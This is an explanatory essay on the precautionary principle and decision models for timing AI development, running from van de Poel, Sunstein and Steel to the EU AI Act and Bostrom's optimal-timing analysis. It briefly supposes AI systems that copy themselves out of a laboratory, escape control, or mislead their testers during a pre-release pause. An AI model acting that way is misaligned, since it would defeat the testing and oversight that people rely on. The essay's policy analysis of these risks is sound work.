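If people do have to learn about a technology by releasing it, the public become experimental subjects, which is what Winner complained about. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed 16 conditions for making such an experiment acceptable. He based them on principles from medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy and treating them justly.

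Under van de Poel's conditions, an experiment on society is acceptable only if there is no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge. Those in charge should contain the risks, expand the experiment deliberately, monitor the results, and be able and willing to stop. The subjects should know about the experiment, have some influence over it, and be free to withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should approve it. Harm should be reversible or, if that is impossible, the victims should be compensated.

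A company that offers a new chatbot to a few thousand informed volunteers could meet most of these conditions. If it published the model's weights, it would fail the condition about stopping, because it could not recall the copies. People cannot easily withdraw even from an ordinary release, since someone who never uses a chatbot may still lose work to people who do. Compensation would be impossible if a system killed everyone. Van de Poel's conditions therefore allow developers to learn a good deal by releasing systems, but not where the possible harm is greatest.

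In *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013), the British researchers Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten asked scientists to consider such matters long before release. They wanted scientists to anticipate possible effects, reflect on their own purposes and assumptions, include the public in the discussion, and change course in response. In direct answer to Collingridge, they want anticipation to prepare people to act on what they learn, and don't claim it will produce reliable predictions.

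They had helped to try this on a British project in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Its scientists planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above the ground, as a step towards finding out whether particles sprayed much higher could cool the planet. The public body that funded the project would allow the test only if an independent panel approved it. The panel was satisfied with safety and regulation, but wanted more work on the technology's possible uses and on what the public thought of it. The scientists later cancelled the test, partly because of concern over a patent application.

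So researchers can stop work that is technically ready and physically harmless because of where it might lead. Stopping was easier in this case because the project was small and the funder could withhold the money. An AI company that pays for its own research answers to no such panel unless a law creates one. The framework also doesn't specify how much understanding the panel should demand.

### Changing the order of inventions

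Differential technological development, Bostrom's proposal to put protective technologies first, doesn't require anyone to stop or ban AI development. Suppose researchers are eight years from a powerful AI system and ten years from a reliable way to control it. People would then have the system for two years before they could reliably control it. If funders moved enough money and staff from the first project to the second that the system took nine years and the control method eight, people would have the control method a year before the system.

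The proposal requires funders to judge only which of two projects is more protective, which takes less foresight than a full forecast. Even that judgment can be hard. For example, a method that makes AI models follow instructions more reliably also makes them more profitable, so it may speed up the development it was meant to make safer.

The principle doesn't always favour delaying AI. Bostrom has argued that it may be better for superintelligence to arrive before certain other dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology, because a safe superintelligence could help manage them. Someone who accepts this reasoning but expects little danger from AI might argue for speeding up its development.

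### How much understanding is enough

The view that development should wait for understanding is most defensible if it requires developers to understand more as the possible harm grows larger and harder to reverse.

The more harm an AI system could cause, the more the burden of proof falls on its makers. The makers of a tool that suggests spelling corrections need to understand very little in advance. They can release it, watch what happens and fix it, as the capacity view recommends. A system that helps run a city's electricity supply could cause serious harm, but engineers could restore the power. Its makers should know how it behaves across the conditions it is likely to meet, introduce it district by district and rehearse switching it off. If a system could cause permanent harm on a vast scale, its makers need good evidence in advance that it won't. If the danger could arise inside the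 laboratory, as with a system able to copy itself out, they need that evidence before they train it.

This standard answers the objection about Gutenberg, and it still lets developers learn by releasing a system when people could survive its failures. One weakness is that developers must estimate the possible harm before they understand the system. They can often make a rough estimate by asking what the system has access to, how many copies there will be, whether people would notice a failure in time, and whether anyone could recall the system. A critic who says that the harm could be unlimited should also have to describe how it would happen, or the standard would again forbid everything.

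The standard also doesn't settle how much evidence is enough at each level, or how to weigh a small chance of permanent disaster against the near certainty of saving many lives. But developers have some influence over which level applies, because reversibility depends partly on design. A company that keeps a model's weights on its own machines, limits what the model can access and adds users gradually needs less evidence than one that publishes the same model for anyone to download.

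## The precautionary principle and its critics

Since the 1970s, governments have tried to write rules for acting against unproven dangers. West German officials based their environmental policy on the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or foresight principle, and Jonas's rule of heeding the bad forecast made him a philosophical forerunner of the idea. Sunstein (2003) reports in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that at least 14 international documents contain some version of it.

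Every version of the precautionary principle combines a possible harm, a level of evidence that the harm might happen, and a response. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel calls these parts the "tripod" and treats all of them as adjustable. Two people can therefore support the principle and want very different laws.

Governments adopted the best-known weak form of the precautionary principle in 1992, as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. They agreed not to use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Principle 15 does not specify who bears the burden of proof or what they must prove.

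In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote a much stronger form of the principle at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They dropped Rio's limits to serious damage and cost-effective measures, and wanted precautions against any threat to health or the environment, even before scientists had fully established cause and effect. They also wanted the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public", to bear the burden of proof. The World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations adopted in 1982, contains an even stricter rule.

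| Version | Possible harm | State of the evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature (1982) | Adverse effects on nature | People do not fully understand the effects | Do not go ahead |
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Scientists are not fully certain | Do not use the uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Any threat to health or the environment | Scientists have not fully established cause and effect | Take precautions, and make the proponent prove safety |

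Suppose a company wants to train a more capable frontier model, and some experts fear that it could do irreversible damage. Under a rule like Rio's, a government could not use the lack of proof as a reason not to require affordable safety tests. Under Wingspread's, the company would have to show that the model was safe. Under the World Charter's, nobody could train the model until people fully understood its possible harms, which is more than most supporters of the understanding view ask.

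Steel describes a dilemma that critics raise against the precautionary principle. They argue that its weak form is trivial, because no reasonable person waits for complete certainty before acting, and that its strong form is irrational. The history of asbestos suggests that the weak form is less trivial than it looks. A British factory inspector warned about the dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999.

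### Sunstein's objection to the strong form

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that a small chance of disaster can justify regulation, but he objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Regulating a technology, leaving it alone, and everything in between all create risks, so the strong form forbids every option if it is applied consistently.

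Germany's retreat from nuclear power illustrates the problem. The government closed reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 because it feared a similar disaster. Plants burning coal and gas replaced much of the lost electricity, and the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha later estimated that most of the cost of the closures came from deaths caused by the resulting air pollution. The strong form of the precautionary principle would have forbidden both the reactors and the coal plants.

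A ban on more capable AI models might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also prevent the discovery of a vaccine or leave AI development to those who ignore the ban. If developers must prove that their models will do no harm, it seems fair to require regulators to prove the same about their bans, but neither could do so.

Sunstein argues that many people think the principle gives guidance because they look at only some of the risks. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and many believe that nature is benign, so a new technology's dangers seem worse than the diseases it might cure. They also focus on dangers that come easily to mind, neglect how unlikely those dangers are, and overlook the side effects of regulation. But people who judge risks by what comes to mind may worry too little about an AI catastrophe on the scale that some experts fear, because nobody can remember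 one.

Some defenders reply that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so the harm a technology does should count for more than the benefits lost by restricting it. Steel rejects this reply because regulating is also an act. A government that bans a useful medicine harms patients rather than merely failing to help them. The reply works better for a developer deciding whether to train a model, since a developer that holds back has only declined to help.

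### When to plan for the worst

Another way to rescue the principle is to limit it to cases in which planning for the worst outcome makes sense. The rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, which decision theorists call "maximin", is a poor one for everyday choices. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

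The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a more persuasive case in 2006, which Sunstein (2024) quotes in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. One option will bring you either $100 or a bullet, and the other either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each result is, you should take the second option. Gardiner borrowed from the political philosopher John Rawls to explain why. He thought maximin reasonable when four conditions hold:

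- nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes;
- the people choosing care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the options they reject could lead to outcomes they cannot accept;
- the outcomes they consider are realistic.

All but one of these are seriously disputed when a company considers training a model well beyond any existing one, and the company's cautious option is to wait.

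Experts offer probabilities of an AI catastrophe, such as Hubinger's 10 per cent, but stating a number does not make it reliable. Sunstein repeats the social theorist Jon Elster's remark that a political scientist could be made to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. He adds that people may know a range without knowing where in it the truth lies. Suppose everyone agreed that waiting a year would lead to a million deaths and would lower the chance of human extinction by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Even the lower figure would save eight million lives on average, so nobody would need maximin to choose waiting. Caution may therefore be right even if Gardiner's condition about probabilities is not met.

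The hardest condition to meet is that people care little about the gains they might give up. Someone with an untreatable cancer cares a lot about a system that might cure it. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst case can also eliminate what he calls "miracles". A supporter of waiting can answer that people would keep the AI they already have, could go on building narrower tools, and would only postpone the other benefits. This answer is good if the wait is short and the narrower tools work well, but much weaker if the wait is permanent.

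People who do care about the gains might prefer a rule called minimax regret. For each way the world might be, they would work out how much worse off each option would leave them than the best option would. That difference is the option's regret, and they would pick the option whose largest regret is smallest. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson used the example of a dying lake to compare this rule with maximin. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, but the lake might also recover without help or die regardless. Suppose the lake's death counts as −12 and the chemical's harm to land animals as −5. Adding the chemical could lead to a total of −17 if the lake dies anyway, while the worst result of leaving the lake alone is −12, so maximin advises leaving it alone. But leaving the lake alone risks a regret of 7, if the chemical would have worked, while adding the chemical risks a regret of only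 5. Minimax regret therefore advises adding the chemical. Both rules have defenders who call them precautionary.

Nearly everyone agrees that human extinction is unacceptable, so the condition about the rejected options is the least disputed. But the cautious option must also guarantee an acceptable outcome. A company that waits alone guarantees very little if a rival trains a similar model a few months later. An agreement that bound every capable developer would come much closer to guaranteeing one.

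Finally, the danger has to be realistic. According to Hopster, scholars who otherwise disagree about the principle agree that a far-fetched fantasy doesn't warrant precaution. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, adds that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, and he complains that well-qualified commentators on AI forget this. His rule is sensible but hard to apply when nobody can assign probabilities. Gardiner's argument requires people to know enough to call a danger credible but too little to say how likely it is. This is possible, because engineers can describe how a bridge might fail, and cite similar bridges that did, without being able to estimate the probability. The equivalent for AI would be a described route to catastrophe whose steps researchers have seen models take in tests.

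Gardiner's conditions therefore support a binding international agreement against training systems that might escape control better than they support one company's decision to cancel a modest upgrade. Steel's more basic objection is that when all the conditions hold, caution sacrifices little and prevents disaster, so almost any sensible rule would recommend it, and the hard cases remain unsolved. A reply to Gardiner, *There is no core to precaution*, denies that any single rule or formula could capture what precaution is.

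Although Sunstein is the precautionary principle's best-known critic, he favours a limited rule for the worst dangers, which he calls the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this rule to AI and concludes that the possibility of an existential disaster justifies regulation even without conclusive evidence.

### Steel's test of consistency

Steel tries to keep the principle useful in hard cases by requiring precautions to be proportionate, meaning both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle used to justify it does not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome of the consistent precautions.

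A rule that bans any activity that might cause irreversible harm would justify a ban on training more capable AI. But the ban might also cause irreversible harm, for example by preventing the discovery of a cure for a disease, so by the same rule governments should not impose it.

With a higher standard of evidence, the rule applies only when scientists have some evidence that the activity will cause irreversible harm. If they have such evidence about a kind of training run and none about the effects of banning it, the ban passes. A government should then ask whether a less burdensome measure would also work, such as letting the developer train the model on secured computers and stop at agreed points for tests. If that gave the same protection, the government should prefer it to the ban on grounds of efficiency.

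This answers Sunstein, because a government no longer has to avoid every imaginable risk. It has to compare the evidence that the technology is dangerous with the evidence that the precaution is. But when the evidence on both sides is equally good, any level of proof that justifies the precaution also counts against it, and people have to find another way to decide. Steel also insists that uncertainty must not become a reason for endless delay, so a government could not avoid the choice by commissioning study after study.

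### One model or the whole series

People who apply the precautionary principle consistently must still choose whether to judge each new AI model separately or the whole series together. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, drawing on work by Johanna Thoma, points out that the risk from any one model may be too small to call for precaution while the risk from the series is large enough. Suppose each new model adds a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a government acts only on risks above 1 per cent. It would approve every model, yet after 50 models the chance that at least one had caused a catastrophe would be nearly 5 per cent.

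The precautionary principle does not specify whether to judge each new model or the industry's overall course. Vredenburgh expects politicians to judge one model at a time, because they have taken a similarly short view of climate change. She therefore doubts that precaution will lead them to ban powerful AI. Her argument also explains how developers and their critics can end up arguing about different questions. A company may be right that its next model adds little risk, while its critics may also be right that the industry's course is reckless.

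A government could respond by setting a limit on total risk in advance and counting each new model against it, much as hospitals track a worker's lifetime dose of radiation. Hospitals can measure radiation with a badge, but nobody has a comparable instrument for the risk of AI.

### The innovation principle

European businesses have promoted an "innovation principle" since 2013. Under its mild form, EU institutions would assess how any proposed rule would affect innovation. Some American writers want the principle to replace precaution altogether.

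In 2019, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington research institute, argued against applying the precautionary principle to AI. It said that most innovations benefit society and pose only modest risks, so governments should clear the way for them and build guardrails where necessary. Its report listed ten ways in which precaution undermines AI, including slower development, higher prices, less economic growth and a weaker position against China. Several of these are the same loss at different stages, since slower development is largely what prevents the growth and the better products.

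ITIF's premise about innovations in general is plausible and a fair starting point for judging an unfamiliar one. But a good average offers little reassurance if one innovation could cause irreversible harm. People learn to identify mushrooms before eating them for the same reason, even though most are not deadly.

*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, argues that regulators developed their methods for older AI systems that analyse large sets of data, and that these methods don't suit models like those behind ChatGPT. It recommends regulating particular applications instead of writing general rules. That would work for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it would not cover a danger that arises while a developer is still training or testing a general model, before anyone has chosen an application.

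JD Vance, the American vice-president, put the case more bluntly at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, saying that the future of AI would be won by building, not by hand-wringing about safety. A blog post from Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics programme, is also sceptical of the precautionary principle, but far less confident. It says the principle can "probably not" help people judge AI development, because experts disagree so widely about the facts, but that "better safe than sorry" is still decent advice when experts talk of an apocalypse.

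After the Paris summit, Maior (2025) defended precaution as a starting point and warned against assuming that the truth lies halfway between two camps. But he expects AI's growing complexity to increase uncertainty until nobody can apply the principle in practice. Although the principle was invented for uncertain cases, people who know too little to tell credible dangers from fanciful ones can't know when precaution is due.

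### Counting both kinds of error

A government deciding whether to permit a technology can block one that would have done more good than harm (a type I error, in statistical terms) or allow a harmful one (a type II error). Supporters of innovation worry about the first error and supporters of precaution about the second.

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025), a working paper from Lancaster University's economics department, argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible. A government can take full account of both the harm from allowing a dangerous technology and the benefits lost by blocking a good one. The paper uses signal detection theory, which engineers developed to help radar operators tell aircraft from noise.

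The central calculation is short. Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that a system is harmful. Let *B* be the cost of wrongly blocking it and *L* the cost of wrongly allowing it. Testers then obtain a result, and ask how many times more likely that result would be from a harmful system than from a harmless one. The government should block the system if this ratio is greater than

(1 − *p*) / *p* × *B* / *L*

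Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an AI system is harmful, and that wrongly allowing it would be 10 times as bad as wrongly blocking it. The threshold for blocking it is 99 ÷ 10, or about 10, so the government should allow the system unless critics produce evidence that is about ten times more likely if the system is harmful than if it is harmless. If wrongly allowing it would instead be 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to 99 ÷ 1,000, or about a tenth, and the government should block the system unless its builder produces evidence that is about ten times more likely if the system is harmless. The higher stakes move the burden of proof from the critics to the builder, even though the chance of harm is the same.

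When mistakes would do moderate harm, the best policy is to wait and monitor. Regulators can do this in a "sandbox", where a company tries out a product for a limited time on a limited number of customers while officials watch. The small scale reduces the harm from any mistakes, and everyone learns more about how harmful they would be at full scale.

The strong forms of the two principles remain incompatible. If people regard a catastrophe as infinitely bad, the threshold falls to zero and no test result could justify going ahead, while if they refuse to accept any loss of innovation, no result could justify stopping. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, discusses Martin Peterson's mathematical argument that precise versions of the precautionary principle are incoherent as decision rules. Allowing one loss to outweigh another may avoid this incoherence, though a critic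 could fairly ask how precaution then differs from careful cost-benefit analysis.

The calculation also has two practical weaknesses when applied to frontier models. Because people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, nobody can list all the possible mistakes and their consequences, and the working paper concludes that its case for sandboxes doesn't extend to such models. And if tests can't distinguish harmful models from harmless ones, the decision depends entirely on people's prior guesses about the danger and how bad mistakes would be. People who start with different guesses will demand opposite policies, and no available test can bring them together, so both sides would benefit from better tests.

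### The record of false alarms

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for historical examples to test whether precaution had often led governments to fight imaginary dangers. The European Environment Agency published their review in 2013, in the second volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. It built on a 2007 study with Martin Krayer von Krauss, in which the three searched the scientific and policy literature, interviewed experts on regulation, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

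They accepted only four cases: food irradiation, the sweetener saccharin, southern corn leaf blight in American maize, and the swine flu of 1976. They rejected the others because they judged that the risk was real, that scientists had not yet settled the matter, that governments had never regulated the supposed danger, that critics had defined the risk too narrowly, or that the real issue was a trade-off between risks. In the swine flu case, the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and doctors linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disorder.

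Hansen and Tickner reviewed only cases that critics had called false alarms, so four out of 88 is not the error rate of precaution. To calculate that rate, researchers would have to check all precautionary measures, or a random sample of them, to see how many proved unnecessary. Critics tend to cite famous cases, and would probably never list a product that a company abandoned early because it expected a regulator to object. Nor would the review count a rule as a false alarm if the danger was real but the rule cost far more than it was worth. Tickner also had a stake in the answer, having co-edited the 1999 book that grew out of the Wingspread conference. The review is still useful against anyone who claims that false alarms are common and easy to name, because critics had supplied the examples.

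The evidence on the other side has a similar flaw. The *Late Lessons* volumes describe governments that ignored early warnings about asbestos and other hazards, but their editors chose cases in which the warnings had proved right. Nobody compiles a comparable history of warnings that governments ignored without consequence.

James Hammitt, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener and colleagues avoided this problem in 2005 by sampling at random. They listed almost 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment, drew 100 of them, and judged for each year from 1970 to 2004 whether Europe or the United States had regulated each risk more strictly. Averaging across the risks, they found no significant difference over the whole period. They found some evidence of a modest shift towards greater European precaution from about 1990, but the most common pattern for a single risk was no change. Wiener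 and his co-editors reached a similarly mixed conclusion from case studies in *The Reality of Precaution* (2011).

This is good evidence against the popular contrast between a fearful Europe and a daring America. It also suggests that endorsing a precautionary principle, as the EU did in its treaties and the United States did not, affects regulators' behavior less than either side assumes. But the researchers compared how strict the rules were, not whether people were better off under them.

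### Precaution in the EU AI Act

The EU's treaties require its environmental policy to follow the precautionary principle, and its courts have extended the principle to public health and safety. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites a ruling that authorities should give these interests precedence over economic ones. It also cites guidance from 2000 in which the European Commission refused to reduce proportionality to an economic cost-benefit analysis. AEI sees the AI Act of 2024 as a product of this tradition.

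That is partly right. The Act bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring. It classes others, including the use of AI to select job applicants, as high-risk, and requires providers of those systems to show that they meet its standards before selling them. This puts a burden of proof on the provider, but a lighter one than AEI's description of a "rigorous testing and approval process" implies, because for most high-risk uses the provider carries out the assessment itself. AEI also relied on a proposed companion law that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI, but the Commission abandoned it in 2025.

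In other respects the Act is closer to ordinary risk management. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which assumes that someone can estimate both. It also requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, one of the main ways the EU applies the innovation principle. The Act therefore contains the weak forms of both the precautionary principle and the innovation principle.

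The Act's rule for the most capable general-purpose models looks more like precaution. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Nobody has to show that the particular model is dangerous. The developer may argue that it isn't, but otherwise must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will.

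Companies don't need permission to train a model under the EU's AI Act, which largely exempts research and development done before a product reaches the market. A company can therefore train a system it can't predict or control, and it doesn't have to prove anything to a European regulator first. The Wingspread group would have put the burden of proof on the company.

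## Formal models of when to build and when to wait

A company that holds back an AI system can still build it next year, but if it builds one it can't recall, it can't change its mind. The American economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of keeping such a choice open in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did the French economist Claude Henry in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974). Arrow and Fisher had wild land in mind, which people can leave alone now and develop later but can't restore once they have developed it.

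The value of waiting is what people gain by delaying an irreversible choice until they know more. The argument for waiting uses probabilities, unlike maximin, and it applies even to someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average result.

Take an invented example. An AI system has a 96 per cent chance of being worth +100 and a 4 per cent chance of being worth −1,000. Building it now is worth 96 − 40 = 56 on average. Waiting a year cuts every value by 10 per cent, because the benefits arrive later. If researchers discover during that year which kind of system it is, they will build only the good kind, so waiting is worth 0.96 × 90 = 86.4. If they discover nothing, they will build it anyway and get 50.4. With *q* as the chance that they learn the truth, waiting is better when

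50.4 + 36*q* > 56

which means that *q* must be more than about 16 per cent. A good average result is therefore not enough to justify building now.

The answer depends heavily on the chance of disaster. If that chance were 1 per cent, building now would be worth 89 and waiting would be worth at most 89.1, so waiting would be better only if researchers were almost certain to learn the truth. If it were 10 per cent, building now would be worth −10, and nobody should build until they knew more.

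The chance of learning depends on what people do while they wait. A pause without specific research planned will probably teach little, so its supporters should be able to name what they expect to find out. The example also assumes that nobody else builds the system in the meantime. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock apply similar reasoning to governments and argue that the case for keeping options open is overwhelmingly strong for anyone who thinks AI could transform society.

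### Learning by waiting and learning by using

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the value of waiting to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. In the model, each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, it causes more damage the more capable it has become, and some of the sectors that adopted it won't be able to switch back.

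Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In the model's numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 per cent, and such a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, 20 quiet years would reduce the chance to about 8 per cent. In the model, the best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do least harm and add the others as confidence grows. If the new technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, full adoption should take about 40 years.

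If the technology raises growth by 1.8 percentage points, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly because a faster-improving technology also becomes dangerous faster, and when most of its benefits lie far in the future, starting a few years late loses little of them. This holds only in sectors where a disaster would destroy more than the technology produces. In other sectors, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

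Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt a new technology too early if they bear only part of the damage it causes. Companies may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors, because a use that harms everyone else can be very profitable, as AI-written disinformation might be for a social media platform. A uniform tax would slow adoption in every sector without changing the order, but a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors could change it.

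The model concerns the use of AI, not its development. In it, the new technology improves every year whether or not anyone adopts it, so a supporter of the capacity view could accept all these results, train the most capable systems possible, and restrict only the settings in which people use them.

The case for delay also depends on how people learn about a technology's harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about them as time passes, as if researchers could find the dangers in a laboratory. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms only when the technology is in use, and that wider use makes them easier to detect.

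Suppose an AI system brings benefits worth 1 a year, and there is a 35 per cent chance that it also does damage worth 4 a year. Using it for a year loses 0.4 on average, so a government that considered only that year would refuse. But if everyone uses it for that year, the government will find out whether it is harmful. It can then stop a harmful system or keep a harmless one, which makes the second year worth 0.65 on average. Adopting the system at once is therefore better than never adopting it, despite the expected loss in the first year.

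This works only if the government can reverse adoption. If it can't, the prospect of learning more should make a government that was inclined to adopt go more slowly, but may give one that was inclined to refuse a reason to try the system on a small scale. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* makes a similar case to the public for small experiments instead of a pause.

Gans accepts that laboratory tests can find many problems in advance, as they do with drugs and building materials. Tests are less useful when the harm depends on how people respond, for example if students lose motivation because a chatbot can write their essays. His argument is strong for harms of this kind and for lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which are his main concerns. In another model, Gans finds that making companies liable for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand.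 But after a catastrophe that nobody survives, no one is left to learn from it or be held liable, so people have to learn about that danger from laboratories, or from weaker systems that resemble the dangerous one closely enough to give a warning.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for becoming much richer. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer. Economists often assume that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, so wellbeing can rise without limit. Another common assumption is that each doubling adds at most half as much as the one before, which limits how much wellbeing wealth can add.

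Jones estimates from what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of dying that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. On that scale, an average American's present wellbeing is about 6. If each doubling of consumption adds half as much wellbeing as the last, no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Someone who could lose 6 by dying and gain less than 1 from greater wealth should be cautious.

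In Jones's simpler model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. If wellbeing has no ceiling, people should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer if they survived but carry about a one in three chance of extinction. With the ceiling of 7, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they shouldn't use the AI at all, even without a ceiling. Jones describes these yearly risks as "completely made up".

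In a second model, people face all the danger when they first switch the AI on. The table gives the highest chance of extinction they should accept, depending on what the AI would bring if it went well.

| What each doubling of consumption adds | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited wealth | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About as much as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
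| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If there is a limit to how much wellbeing a person can have, unlimited wealth justifies little more risk than fast growth does. Longer lives justify taking much more risk, because for an individual, a lower chance of dying from disease can directly offset a higher chance of dying from AI.

Jones acknowledges that his calculation treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one in ten chance that everyone dies. Many people think extinction is worse, since it also prevents all later generations from existing. When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but can rise above 90 per cent if AI also halves the death rate, because future people would live longer too. A result that varies this much is a poor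 basis for policy, but it shows that the claim most in need of examination is that AI would greatly lengthen people's lives.

### Waiting while people die

Longer life is also central to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases their life expectancy when

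(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so they would gain even from a risk of nearly 97 per cent.

This conclusion depends mostly on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the highest acceptable risk would be a third. The conclusion also depends on counting only people who are already alive. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and notes that his earlier work found that even very long delays could be justified for their sake if waiting made extinction less likely.

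Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Each year of waiting costs the lives of those who die in the meantime, about 2.5 per cent of the population in his model. People should continue to wait only while a year of research saves more lives on average than that. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent. According to Bostrom's formula:

- if research removes 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, people should launch immediately;
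- if it removes 10 per cent, they should wait about nine years and launch when the risk is 19 per cent;
- if it removes 50 per cent, they should wait about four years and launch when the risk is 3 per cent;
- if it removes 90 per cent, they should wait less than two years and launch when the risk is 1 per cent.

In Bostrom's model, a short wait is enough if safety improves very quickly. If it improves very slowly, most people alive today would die before the risk fell much, so launching immediately is better for them in the model, even with a 50% chance of extinction. Supporters of the understanding view would conclude instead that developers should not launch a system while they are learning almost nothing about how to control it. Much of this disagreement is about whether future people count, as Hans Jonas argued they should.

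In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can study the system itself instead of guessing what it will be like. The best time to pause is then between building it and releasing it, usually for some months or a few years, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lets developers test the system as they go and launch early if it passes, or later if it repeatedly fails.

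Under this approach, developers build whatever they are able to build but release only systems whose consequences they understand. It fails if the finished system could escape or mislead its testers, because the danger would then arise before the pause began.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or to the military. Computing power might build up during the pause, allowing AI to advance in a dangerous leap afterward. A temporary halt might become permanent. These possibilities are plausible, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are, so they can't simply be subtracted from the benefits. He says his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, and when he introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he advised readers not to fixate on its specific numbers.

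People also differ in how long they should want to wait. Bostrom's reasoning implies that old or ill people should want superintelligence sooner than young, healthy people, who have more time to wait for the risk to fall. Jones's model similarly implies that poor people have more reason to accept the risk, because they gain more from extra consumption. Choosing a single best date for humanity therefore involves an unstated decision about whose interests come first.

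### Races and lone actors

These planners have no competitors, but AI developers do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how much care to take, which can be measured by the chance that its finished system is safe. Taking more care slows a team down, and the first team to finish wins.

Suppose the leading team is far enough ahead that its rival could overtake it only by taking 30 percentage points less care. If the rival thinks the leader's victory would be as bad as a disaster, it will take almost any risk to prevent that victory. The leader can stay ahead only by cutting its own care to 30 per cent, because the rival would then have to give up care entirely to overtake it. The leader then wins, but its system has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the rival thinks losing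 would be only half as bad as a disaster, the leader can keep its care at 60 per cent, and the risk falls to 40 per cent.

In the model, additional teams and greater hostility can both raise the risk, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. Knowing more about one another's progress raises it too, because teams that discover they are in a close race have a reason to take fewer precautions. The model assumes that the winner takes everything and that precautions always slow a team down. These assumptions seem too pessimistic for ordinary AI products, since customers will pay for reliability. They are more plausible for the last stage of a race to build a system that its builders expect to give them a decisive lead.

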